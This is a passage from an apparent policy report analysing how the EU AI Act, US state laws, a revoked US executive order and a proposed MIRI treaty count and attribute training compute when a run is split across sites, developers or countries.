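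Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law. In their study for the Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26. They thought regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 would cover too many older ones. Their projections of how many models would pass 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so a fixed figure is hard to plan around.

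The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one by April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. A higher threshold would exempt more models but would treat split and single-site runs alike.

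### What goes into the total

The detailed counting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer who counts differently will probably have to defend its method.

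Under the guidelines' general rule, a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market, should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes any compute that directly updates the weights. If the model was made by merging or averaging weights, or by starting from existing weights, the provider should also count the compute used to train those weights.

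Together these rules cover the main ways of splitting a run. Every replica's compute in a DiLoCo run counts, whether the run is described as a single model that several sites update or as several copies that the sites keep averaging. In a pipeline run, each participant's compute counts too, because it updates the weights of the layers that participant trains. Sequential splits are also covered, because the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, including work that others do on the provider's behalf.

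The hardware formula extends naturally to several sites. For a run whose number of chips changes, the guidelines tell providers to calculate each period separately and add the results. They can do the same by site:

C = N₁L₁H₁U₁ + N₂L₂H₂U₂ + …

For each site, N is the number of chips, L the seconds of use, H the chips' peak speed and U the share of that speed they achieve. If three sites perform 5, 4 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP on one model, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the presumption applies, although no site exceeded half of the threshold. Operations count equally at any numerical precision, so 8-bit operations count in full.

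The general rule covers the compute that sites use to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, because those attempts contribute to the model's capabilities. Generating them took about 80% of the reinforcement learning compute in INTELLECT-2. The guidelines also explicitly cover synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. A provider who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten should count the compute for all 100.

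Erben and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11, or 1/540 as much. They would count the search compute, because the moves depended on the program's current state and would have been much less useful for training a different program. They would not count compute used to generate synthetic data that any developer could reuse. The Commission's position is stricter, since it exempts that compute only if the data is publicly accessible.

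### What stays out of the total

Providers don't have to count compute spent on evaluating a model, training separate models that score its answers, or doing research that helps only by teaching the staff something. They can also leave out recomputation, in which chips recalculate intermediate results to save memory. This exclusion could matter a little for a run on small machines, which are more likely to be short of memory.

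In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. The European Commission also leaves the teacher's training compute out of the smaller model's total. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article for the law firm Fenwick, Harned had identified distillation as a possible weakness of the threshold, but noted that regulators could still classify the smaller model by its capabilities.

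Whether discarded work counts toward the total is not fully settled. Teutonic-I was improved through a contest among participants, and the 1,960 losing submissions contributed nothing to the final weights. That suggests leaving them out, and Erben and colleagues recommend ignoring discarded branches of training. But the contest worked by producing many candidates and keeping the best, much like the provider in the guidelines' example who generates 100 samples to get ten. Exclusion still seems the better reading, because that example concerns data and the losing submissions were alternative models. Teutonic-I is small enough to stay below the threshold either way, but for a contest near the threshold, counting the losing submissions could make the total several times larger.

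The guidelines let providers choose how to estimate the total, as long as they document their assumptions. Erben and colleagues had proposed a stricter rule, under which every provider would make both a hardware-based and a model-based estimate and take their geometric mean (the square root of their product). In the 23 cases they examined, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Requiring both would help with split runs in particular, because the model-based estimate, which uses parameters and tokens, does not depend on a complete list of sites. If a developer left a site out of the hardware count, the two estimates would diverge.

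### A lower threshold that public runs have already passed

The Commission also treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if the model generates text, speech, images or video. This threshold uses a narrower definition of training compute, which covers only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights, so compute used to generate training data probably doesn't count.

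Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, well above this threshold. Consilience used nearly three times the threshold, and INTELLECT-1 used about 60% of it. Strangers in many places contributed the chips for Covenant-72B, but that makes no difference to the total. As an exception, a model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks. Consilience scored slightly below chance on MMLU, so its developers could at least argue that this exception applies.

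The duties at this level are light. A provider who supplies a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release their weights under a genuinely open licence, without charging for the model, are exempt from the documentation duties but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. The exemption ends once a model counts as posing systemic risk, so a public network that reached 10^25 FLOP would face all the duties even if it gave the model away.

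### Models assembled from separately trained parts

Adding up compute becomes harder when developers train parts separately, because the parts may share an ancestor. Branch-Train-MiX, the mixture of experts described earlier, shows the problem at a small scale. Its four experts were an original Llama 2 model, which took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and three copies with further training on 453 billion tokens in total. That further training took:

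6 × (7 × 10^9) × (453 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP

The total before the final joint training is 1.03 × 10^23 if the original is counted once. Counting it once for every expert would raise that to about 3.55 × 10^23, most of it computing that Meta did only once.

Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base model once and then adding the compute that is unique to each part. They would count only the largest total of any one part for what they call bootstrapped models, where developers start from existing weights, for instance to build a mixture of experts. A mixture built from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26. They reason that combining models mostly pools existing abilities rather than creating new ones. They concede that this rule could conceal compute and that regulators might have to reconsider it.

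Branch-Train-MiX fits both descriptions, because its developers averaged some weights and kept others as separate experts. Under the rule for bootstrapped models, its total would be about 9.3 × 10^22 instead of 1.03 × 10^23, with the joint training excluded from both figures. The gap is small because most of the compute went into the shared base. For ten models with no shared base, the totals would differ by a factor of ten.

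The guidelines avoid this conflict by covering merging, averaging and starting from existing weights in one paragraph and including the training compute in every case. This rule is safer for a regulator. Erben and colleagues note that merging brings diminishing returns, so the rule may overstate what a merged model can do, but the provider can contest the classification.

The same rule settles part of the question about FlexOlmo, where owners of private data train experts at different times. If a marketed model includes an expert, the compute used to train that expert counts toward the model's total, even if the training happened a year after the rest. If a user removes the expert, there is a good case for subtracting its compute from the total.

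In a system like DiPaCo, even a regulator who treated one path as the model would have to count the training of other paths that updated that path's modules. Other systems combine models without changing their weights. Harned describes a "mixture of agents" in which six openly available language models receive one another's answers and together beat GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of the time, on a test of how well models follow instructions. Harned found it unclear how compute thresholds would apply to such a system. Erben and colleagues would not add up the six models' training compute, because combining their answers changes no parameters.

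### When the developer has to notify

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Notification is usually due before the model meets the threshold, because the Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations.

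Whoever coordinates a distributed run can normally make that estimate, because dividing the work requires a plan. The estimate is harder to make for an open network, because participants can join and leave during the run. For these runs, the important duty is to keep the estimate up to date. A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold should monitor actual and expected compute during and after training, and notify if the total is going to cross it.

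The notification should include the estimate to two significant figures and a description of how the provider calculated it. The guidelines do not specifically call for a list of sites, so the Commission could learn the size of a run without learning where it took place. Erben and colleagues wanted providers to report the number and type of chips, expected utilisation and, for training in several places, possibly the network between the sites. They also considered training that passes from one provider to another, and suggested that the duty to notify should arise once it is reasonably certain that the original and added compute will together exceed the threshold.

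The developer of an inefficient split run could benefit from the right to contest the presumption. If the model gained little capability from its training compute, poor benchmark scores would be evidence that it does not match the most advanced models. But the provider has to supply that evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission considers it.

A provider can't delay its duties by failing to notify the Commission, because the Commission can designate the model anyway, and the duties then date from when the model met the condition. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

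### When another developer continues the training

The guidelines treat independent developers differently from a single provider and the people working for it. A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The European Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of a legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

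Above the one-third threshold, the original training compute still counts toward the new provider's total, because the new provider started from existing weights. A model that began below 10^25 FLOP can therefore end up above it. If the original model already posed systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to pose it too.

A company that modifies another company's model using less than one-third of the original training compute does not become a provider, and the original provider is not normally responsible for what an unrelated company does later. A model's total compute can therefore grow without anyone having a clear duty to report it. The Commission chose the one-third figure so that ordinary fine-tuning would not turn thousands of companies into regulated providers, and it said that few modifications reached that level at the time. However, post-training has been growing. Erben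 and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, received about 20% of its compute after pre-training. That equals a quarter of the pre-training compute, so an unrelated company could have done all of the post-training without becoming the provider.

FlexOlmo shows how small additions build up. Each expert in the experiment trained on 50 billion tokens, 5% of the trillion used to train the public model. Seven such experts would add 35%, slightly more than a third, though no single owner would have contributed more than 5%. Tokens are only a rough guide to compute here, because each expert trained alongside a frozen copy of the public model. Still, if contributors test only their own shares, they can miss a change that would show up in a test of the finished model.

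This gap has limits. The one-third figure is an indicator, and the Commission says that every case needs its own assessment. Companies that divide the stages under a common plan are not unrelated either, because work done on a provider's behalf counts toward the provider's total. The next section covers who the provider is in such an arrangement. The Commission can also use its power to designate capable models here. But the Act has no automatic trigger for a model that many independent developers built up in small steps.

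### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. As in Europe, the definition does not depend on where the training happens or at how many sites, so a company that trains one model in five data centres has to add up the compute from all five.

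SB 53's list of stages differs slightly from the European one in that it names reinforcement learning, which recital 111 does not, but does not mention synthetic data. A developer could argue that generating training text for a model is not part of its "training run". That argument would be weak for the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, since reinforcement learning cannot happen without them.

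SB 53 is less clear about a run split among several developers. To be a frontier developer, a person must have trained or started to train a frontier model, and must have used or intend to use more than 10^26 operations on it. If unrelated companies each supply part of the compute, the model may therefore qualify as a frontier model while none of them qualifies as a frontier developer. But because the definition of a frontier model refers to modifications of earlier models, a court could instead attribute the preceding model's compute to the company that built on it.

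The act's heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to frontier developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The act has no similar provision for combining affiliates' compute.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of the same year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) adds that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Audits could help with split runs, since an auditor can ask for records from every site. If both states attach duties to a developer's own compute, as California does, it is also unclear how their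 laws treat models with several developers.

The vetoed Californian bill, SB 1047, would have set a fixed threshold for later developers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have become a separate covered model. Unlike under the European one-third rule, a company would not have needed to know how much compute went into the original.

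### The American order and its single-site tests

Executive Order 14110 contained three tests that people often confuse. The first required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, wherever they trained them.

The cluster test counted only machines in a single data centre, joined by networking of more than 100 Gbit/s. Two sites that each had three-quarters of the required 10^20 operations per second would both have fallen below the threshold, even if they were training the same model. The test would therefore be poor at detecting a run like Google's, which was spread across four regions.

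The cloud-customer test was meant to identify foreign customers who trained powerful models on American cloud services. It combined the other two conditions, requiring more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the single-site definition. Harned pointed out this combination and cited DiPaCo as an example of research that could let developers train frontier models without triggering cluster rules. A foreign customer's split run could have exceeded 10^26 operations and still fallen outside the test solely because the machines were at different sites. The order's model threshold therefore ignored location for the reporting duty but not for cloud customers, although it is usually summarized as ignoring location altogether.

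SB 1047 used the same speed and capacity figures to define a cluster but, as Harned notes, did not require the cluster to be in a single data centre. That would have closed part of the gap. Ordinary data parallelism between distant sites needs links of about that speed or faster, so sites that trained this way might have counted as one cluster. Sites that used low-communication methods over slower links would still have counted separately.

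The Commerce Department proposed regulations on both subjects in 2024. One would have required developers of large models and owners of large clusters to report regularly, and the other would have required cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report certain training runs. Neither was final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting proposal depended on that order. The customer proposal also relied on a 2021 order, which remained in place, so part of the legal basis for identity checks survived. But neither proposal imposed any duties, and the single-site tests never became a lasting part of American law.

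In the table, "splitting" means that one developer divides a run among several sites:

| Rule and status | Unit counted | Stages included | Effect of splitting | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic risk (in force) | More than 10^25 FLOP for one model | Pre-training, non-public synthetic data, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, merged weights | None | Small modifications by independent developers |
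| Commission's sign of a general-purpose model (non-binding guidelines) | More than 10^23 FLOP for one model | Compute that directly updates the weights | None | Compute for generating training data |
| California's SB 53 (in force); New York and Illinois have similar laws | More than 10^26 operations for one model | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | None | Models to which several developers contribute compute |
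| SB 1047 (vetoed), cluster definition | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking | Not applicable | None if the links are fast enough | Sites with slow links |
| Order 14110, model reports (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations for one model | Training, without a list of stages | None | No longer in force |
| Order 14110, cluster reports (revoked) | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre | Not applicable | Each site counts alone | Runs across several smaller sites |
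| Order 14110, foreign cloud customers (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations on a single-site cluster | Training, without a list of stages | Can take the run outside the test | Split runs, and customers with several cloud companies |

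## When parts of a run sit in several countries, who answers for it and where?

The thresholds in Europe and California apply to all the compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are. But a threshold only matters if someone has a duty when a model crosses it, and a state can only enforce that duty if it has authority over that party or over part of the run. It is easy to say who is responsible when one company plans the whole run, but it gets harder as more parties share control. Even with a single company, it can be hard to say where the run takes place.

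### One company, with its own sites or rented ones

Suppose a company trains a model in its own data centres in three countries. Its staff set the training plan, its software combines the updates, and it controls the copy of the weights stored at each site. Existing definitions easily cover this company. It is the provider under the AI Act if it puts the model on the European market. California's law and the amended text of New York's RAISE Act, on the State Senate's website, both set a threshold of 10^26 operations and define a frontier developer in much the same way, by the compute that a person uses or intends to use on a model.

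A large company often owns a foreign data centre through a local subsidiary, which is a separate legal person. New York's act, like California's law, combines the revenue of affiliated companies but has no provision for combining their compute. However, the act's definition of a "person" includes joint ventures, syndicates and any "group of persons acting in concert". Subsidiaries that carry out one parent company's training plan fit that description well, so a court could treat them as a single developer and count all their compute together.

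A company that rents from several cloud companies, as Prime Intellect did for OpenDiLoCo, also controls the plan and how updates are combined. The cloud companies store the weights on their machines much as a warehouse stores a customer's goods. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host or use other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's act. The same should be true of a company that only rents out chips for training, because the customer decides what the chips compute. The regulator then has one clear party to deal with. But the cloud companies' records, which would show the size of the run, may be in several other countries, and the act does not require cloud companies to report their customers.

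### A consortium: Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, started Project Tapestry so that institutions in different countries could train a model together without handing over sensitive data. Each partner receives a shared base model, trains it further on its own machines and data, and sends back only the weights or the changes to them. The project merges these into a new base model, and the cycle repeats. This is close to DiLoCo with a different institution at each site. *Project Tapestry* reports that the project completed its first trials on 1 September 2026, at four sites in India, Australia and the United States. The participants included BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian programme, and Monash University in Australia.

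Tapestry's plans give a lot of authority to the centre, although the AI Alliance writes that the project has "no single authority over the run". In its *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, partners submit their updates for review before anybody merges them. Engineers at the workshop discussed keeping a history of every contribution, giving some people the right to approve changes, as in open-source software projects, and being able to remove one partner's update later. According to the AI Alliance's technical website, a provisional work group chooses the starting model and decides how the partners' training will improve it. Whoever does these jobs decides what goes into the model, and so acts as the coordinator even without the title.

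The first trials seem to have been less closely coordinated than this. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished its data first, and merged only a couple of updates from its peer, so its final model probably came mostly from its own training. The trials also gave the project a technical reason to coordinate more closely, because halving the number of merges while holding total training constant made the result about a third worse.

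Under the European Commission's guidelines, a consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, though in some cases the consortium itself may be. Tapestry's provider would probably be either the AI Alliance, which plans to host the project within its own non-profit structure, or a new legal entity. In September the alliance was still working on the project's governance and legal form. Until it settles them, a regulator would have to work out who the coordinator is from what people do.

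New York's phrase "group of persons acting in concert" fits a consortium better than any other wording in these laws. New York could use it to treat all the members as one developer even if none had passed 10^26 operations alone. But the definition is less certain to cover governments, because the same phrase begins with "nongovernmental". Countries that linked their national computing centres could argue that their group was not a "person".

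The act's penalties are another weak point. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from large frontier developers, whose annual revenue combined with their affiliates' exceeds $500 million. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, belongs to it, or shares an owner with it. An ordinary consortium member controls no other member, so its revenue would not count on that basis. A court might add up the members' revenue because the group itself is the developer, but the act doesn't mention this case. A non-profit consortium could therefore be required to publish a transparency report and report safety incidents, but face no civil penalty under that provision if it failed to.

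A coordinator would also have to answer for data and compute it cannot inspect. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, but Tapestry's partners keep their sensitive data to themselves. The project plans to have them describe it instead, including its source, licence, privacy status and the country it belongs to. The coordinator could write a summary from these descriptions, but couldn't check them against the data. It would have a similar problem with compute, since each partner runs its own machines, though the planned history of contributions would at least show who had trained what.

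An order to the coordinator would not necessarily stop the work either. Christopher Nguyễn, the project's chief architect, wants its technical design to guarantee that nobody can take the model away from a participant. This would protect a university if a sponsor changed strategy. It would also leave every partner with a working base model that it could continue training if a regulator shut down the central part of the project.

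So far, these questions apply only to a plan. The alliance intended to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale model in summer 2027 at the earliest, if it could find the computing power, data and money.

### A protocol with no owner

Every large public run so far has had somebody in charge. Kryś and colleagues describe a run with nobody in charge. Machines would join without needing permission, prove their work to each other cryptographically, and merge updates among themselves. The network would reorganise itself whenever a machine failed.

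In such a run, the training plan is part of the software. The people who wrote it may have no power to change it once others are using it, and a participant can leave but cannot stop the others. Depending on the training method, either every participant holds the complete weights or perhaps nobody does.

The person who starts the run seems the best candidate for a regulated party. New York's definition of a frontier developer includes somebody who "initiated the training" of a frontier model. But that person must also have used, or intend to use, the required amount of compute, and it is doubtful whether starting a program that strangers run on their own machines counts as "using" their compute. The programmers who wrote the software are a weaker candidate, because publishing a training program is not the same as training a model. The participants might together be a group acting in concert,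 since they follow the same plan to build the same model, but they may never have made an agreement with each other or even know each other's names.

Even if a court accepted one of these arguments, a group of anonymous contributors has no office, no bank account and probably no revenue. Kryś and colleagues conclude that a true peer-to-peer run might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". That seems right, but regulators should be slow to accept a project's claim that it has no owner. Covenant-72B, for example, let strangers take part, but one company still made the important decisions.

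### Quebec, Atlanta and Frankfurt

An article on the website of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) describes a demonstration by a team working with SPRIND, the German federal agency for disruptive innovation. The team trained several reference models, including a language model and a speech model, using NVIDIA chips in Quebec and AMD chips in Atlanta. It managed both sites from Frankfurt, where the machines had only ordinary processors. The two training sites exchanged their updates directly with each other.

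The project was a test of infrastructure, and nothing in the article suggests that its models came close to a legal threshold. But the same arrangement with far more chips would give three governments a claim. Canada could point to the chips in Quebec, and the United States to those in Atlanta. Germany could point to the team, which set up and controlled the work from there, although the country had none of the training chips and so practically none of the FLOP.

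The result depends on which test a law uses to locate a run:

| Test | Quebec and Atlanta demonstration | Tapestry's first trials |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips stand | Canada and the United States | India, Australia and the United States |
| Where the coordinator sits | Germany, judging by the control machines | Unclear |
| Where the updates come together | Probably Canada and the United States | Probably at the separate sites |
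| Where the developer has its legal home | Probably Germany | Several countries, until the consortium has a legal entity |

The best reason to use the location of the chips is that the computing happens there. A large data centre is also hard to move, and the host state can inspect it or order it to shut down. But this test gives a split run as many locations as it has sites, and each host state may have only a small part of the run. The work is also much easier to move than the data centre. In a second study, the same team let sites join and leave the training depending on when electricity was plentiful, so the run had no fixed set of host states.

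A test based on the coordinator would identify the party that knows the most about the run. The coordinator has the training plan, can estimate the total compute and can usually stop the run. However, its machines are a poor guide to its location, because Frankfurt's role in the demonstration required a few ordinary servers, which a team can rent in almost any country. A test based on where the decision-makers work would be more stable, because people are harder to move. Many tax treaties similarly locate companies by their "place of effective management". Such a test could still be hard to apply to an organisation like Tapestry, whose engineers and steering committee are spread over several countries.

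The place where updates are merged is the weakest of the four legal tests, though it has a logical appeal because merging turns separate pieces of training into one model. Merging takes very little computing, so it is the easiest part of a run to move. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo merges updates on ordinary processors, and the participants in Covenant-72B exchanged their updates through a commercial storage service. In many designs the sites merge updates among themselves, so there is no central place.

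Assigning responsibility by the developer's legal home usually gives a single answer that anybody can look up, and it identifies somebody a court can summon and fine. A company can register in another country with some paperwork, or put the project in a foreign subsidiary. Moving the researchers, investors and customers is much harder, which limits how many companies would do it for this reason alone. The more serious objection is that if the developer's home country had no rules, the host states would have no say over a large run on their territory. The test also fails for a protocol with no owner, because it has no legal home.

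None of these tests works well alone. The chips and the developer's legal home are the hardest to move, while the coordinator has the information a regulator needs. A state could therefore apply its law when any one of several connections exists, and put the duties on the coordinator. However, several states may then claim jurisdiction over the same run and give conflicting orders. The AI Act mostly avoids this problem by applying its duties to models on the European market, wherever the developer trained them.

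### "In whole or in part in New York"

New York's RAISE Act uses several connections to the state, applying only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" there. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments moved the territorial clause to a new section but did not change its wording, as a comparison with the earlier version in Counsel Stack's *§ 1424 — Scope* (2026) shows.

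The clause works separately from the compute threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and performs a tenth of them in Buffalo. Both conditions hold, because the model as a whole exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations and the developer trained part of it in New York. The act does not require the Buffalo share, 2 × 10^25 operations, to reach the threshold on its own. The EU's Court of Justice took a comparable approach to a cross-border power line in its Kärnten judgment, which the next section discusses.

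The act sets no minimum for "in part", and it defines "deploy" but not "develop". Running one replica in New York is surely part of developing a model. Engineers in Manhattan who design the model and direct its training in other states are probably developing it there too. It is less clear whether a server in New York that only merges updates would count. A developer's legal home in New York is not enough by itself, so the clause would not apply if the company did all its work elsewhere and nobody deployed or operated the model in the state.

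The act's text covers more than developers who make their models available in New York, which is how Davis Wright Tremaine describes its scope. The difference matters for a model that a company trains partly in New York and keeps for its own use, but hardly matters for a popular commercial model, which people in New York will use anyway. The act has duties that apply to internal use, such as sending the state regular summaries of the risks.

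It also matters for consortia such as Tapestry, which includes Stony Brook University on Long Island. If Tapestry trained a model above the threshold and Stony Brook did some of the training there, the consortium would have developed the model partly in New York. The act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research, but as worded, the exemption covers the university and not its partners in India or Australia. However, sending the weights to Stony Brook for training would not count as deployment, because the definition excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

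MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such clause. It suggests that the clause could help New York defend its act under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far a state can burden trade with other states. That defence would presumably be stronger when the act is applied to a model with a large New York site than to one whose only link to the state is a single server.

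From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must also register by filing a disclosure statement if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York, under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The statement must give the developer's main place of business, New York offices, major owners and contacts. The listed items do not include data centres, so New York will not necessarily learn where a registered developer trains its models.

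### When the place of training decides a case

The English case of Getty Images against Stability AI shows how a legal claim can depend on where training took place. Getty, a photo agency, sued in January 2023. It alleged that Stability AI, a London company, had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to LexBlog, Stability's main defence to this allegation was that the training had happened outside the United Kingdom.

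Stability's legal home gave the court authority over the company, but British copyright covers copying in the United Kingdom, so Getty also had to show that the training took place there. The trial began on 9 June 2025. Getty dropped the training claim during closing arguments on 26 June, according to Shoosmiths' *Getty drops primary copyright claim against stability AI*, almost two and a half years after it had sued. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* reports that Getty accepted there was no evidence of training in the country. Getty's claim that Stability had infringed its database rights depended on the same facts, so it ended too.

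One remaining claim depended on location in a different way. British law also restricts importing an article if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, explains that Getty argued the model's weights were such an article. Training the model abroad did not defeat this claim, because the court had to treat the training as if it had happened in the United Kingdom. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim in November 2025, holding that the weights had never contained copies of Getty's photographs and so the model was not an infringing copy.

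Getty's case leaves open whether training a model on copyrighted works in the United Kingdom is lawful. The judge later recorded in the court's order that she had not ruled on the training claim, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Getty took the importation claim to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, but that appeal does not revive the training claim.

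The court also did not have to choose between the four tests for locating a run, because Getty conceded where the training took place and nobody argued that a run was partly British because its coordinator sat there. If one of several sites had been in England, Getty might have had a claim only for the photographs copied there. Those could have been a small part of the total, since in most split runs each site trains on its own share of the data. The case is also about copyright, and a legislature can give a safety law a wider reach, as New York has done. The case is most useful to regulators as a lesson about evidence, because Getty had to prove where another company had trained its model and could not.

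A Munich court took a different approach to foreign training in 2026. GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for musicians, had sued the American company Suno over its music generator. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court accepted jurisdiction over copying that Suno had done in the United States for training. It then applied American copyright law, spending 30 pages on fair use, and found that Suno had infringed. The place of training determined which country's law applied, but it didn't block the claim. Courts can apply foreign law in private disputes like this one, but regulators usually enforce only their own state's rules. A German regulator, for example, could not fine a developer under New York's RAISE Act.

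## How could a rule add up the pieces?

A rule can add up all the computing that went into the same model, that one owner controls, that was done at sites working together, or that took place within a set period. Counting by model gives the most complete total for a split run, but it needs an exception for small contributions, because otherwise anyone who slightly adjusted a large open model would count as a frontier developer. Lawmakers can also ban splitting a run to evade a rule, or set a cluster limit low enough that each site exceeds it alone.

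### One run in four countries

Suppose developers train a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters on 5 × 10^13 tokens. By the 6ND rule, pre-training takes:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Sites in three countries share this work equally, so each performs 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A site in a fourth country then does the reinforcement learning, which takes another 3 × 10^25 and brings the total to 1.5 × 10^26. Any three of the four sites together exceed California's threshold of 10^26, but no two do. Each site exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 on its own, so for a run of this size, how a rule adds up the pieces matters mainly for thresholds like California's.

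If pre-training takes 100 days and the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, each of the three main sites needs a peak of:

(4 × 10^25) / (100 × 86,400 × 0.4) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second

Executive Order 14110 required reports on computing clusters only if they could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A single site that did all the pre-training in the same time would have needed about 3.5 × 10^19, so it would have been exempt too. Adding the three sites together would therefore not have brought this run over the limit.

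### A limit low enough to cover each site

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, has drafted a treaty with much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, while smaller runs would need no approval. Members would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that already existed when the treaty began.

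The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. The definition sets no condition on location or ownership, so a run spread over four countries can still be one run. The example run performs 150 times as much computation as the ban permits. Each main site alone performs 40 times the permitted amount, so the run would break the ban even if nobody added the sites together. Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They describe the figures as guesses and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

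To make the training limits enforceable, the draft requires states to register and monitor every "covered chip cluster", defined as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition is an aggregation rule because it counts distant sites working together as one cluster, however slow the connection between them.

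Each main site in the example has about 700 times the capacity of 16 H100s, so its host state would have to register it even if nobody knew the other sites existed. This is the advantage of a low limit, but such a limit also covers many more organisations. Scher and colleagues note that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few hobbyists could afford. Many universities and ordinary companies can afford them, and they would have to accept monitoring even though most will never train a large model.

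MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a weakness in the definition and an amendment to it. The original wording already forbade unregistered small clusters from training a large model together, but inspectors who found one cluster might be unable to show that it was connected to others. The amended definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips, the amount on 16 H100s. Inspectors can check that figure at a single site. The limit also restricts the size of the model an unregistered site can hold, which matters because every DiLoCo replica contains the whole model.

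Rahman (2026), who works with MIRI, found in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that sites below the limits could in principle exceed the training thresholds, but at steeply rising cost. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the three training limits and the figure of 16 H100s.

A state that wants to regulate only the largest developers is unlikely to choose a cluster limit of this kind. It needs a rule that adds up the compute used at different sites.

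### Counting by model

The four sites in the example might belong to one company, or to four independent institutions that follow a common plan. Four strangers might also train the model in turn, each starting from weights that the last one published. The table gives the largest total that each rule would reach, assuming that one company would finish the run within a year:

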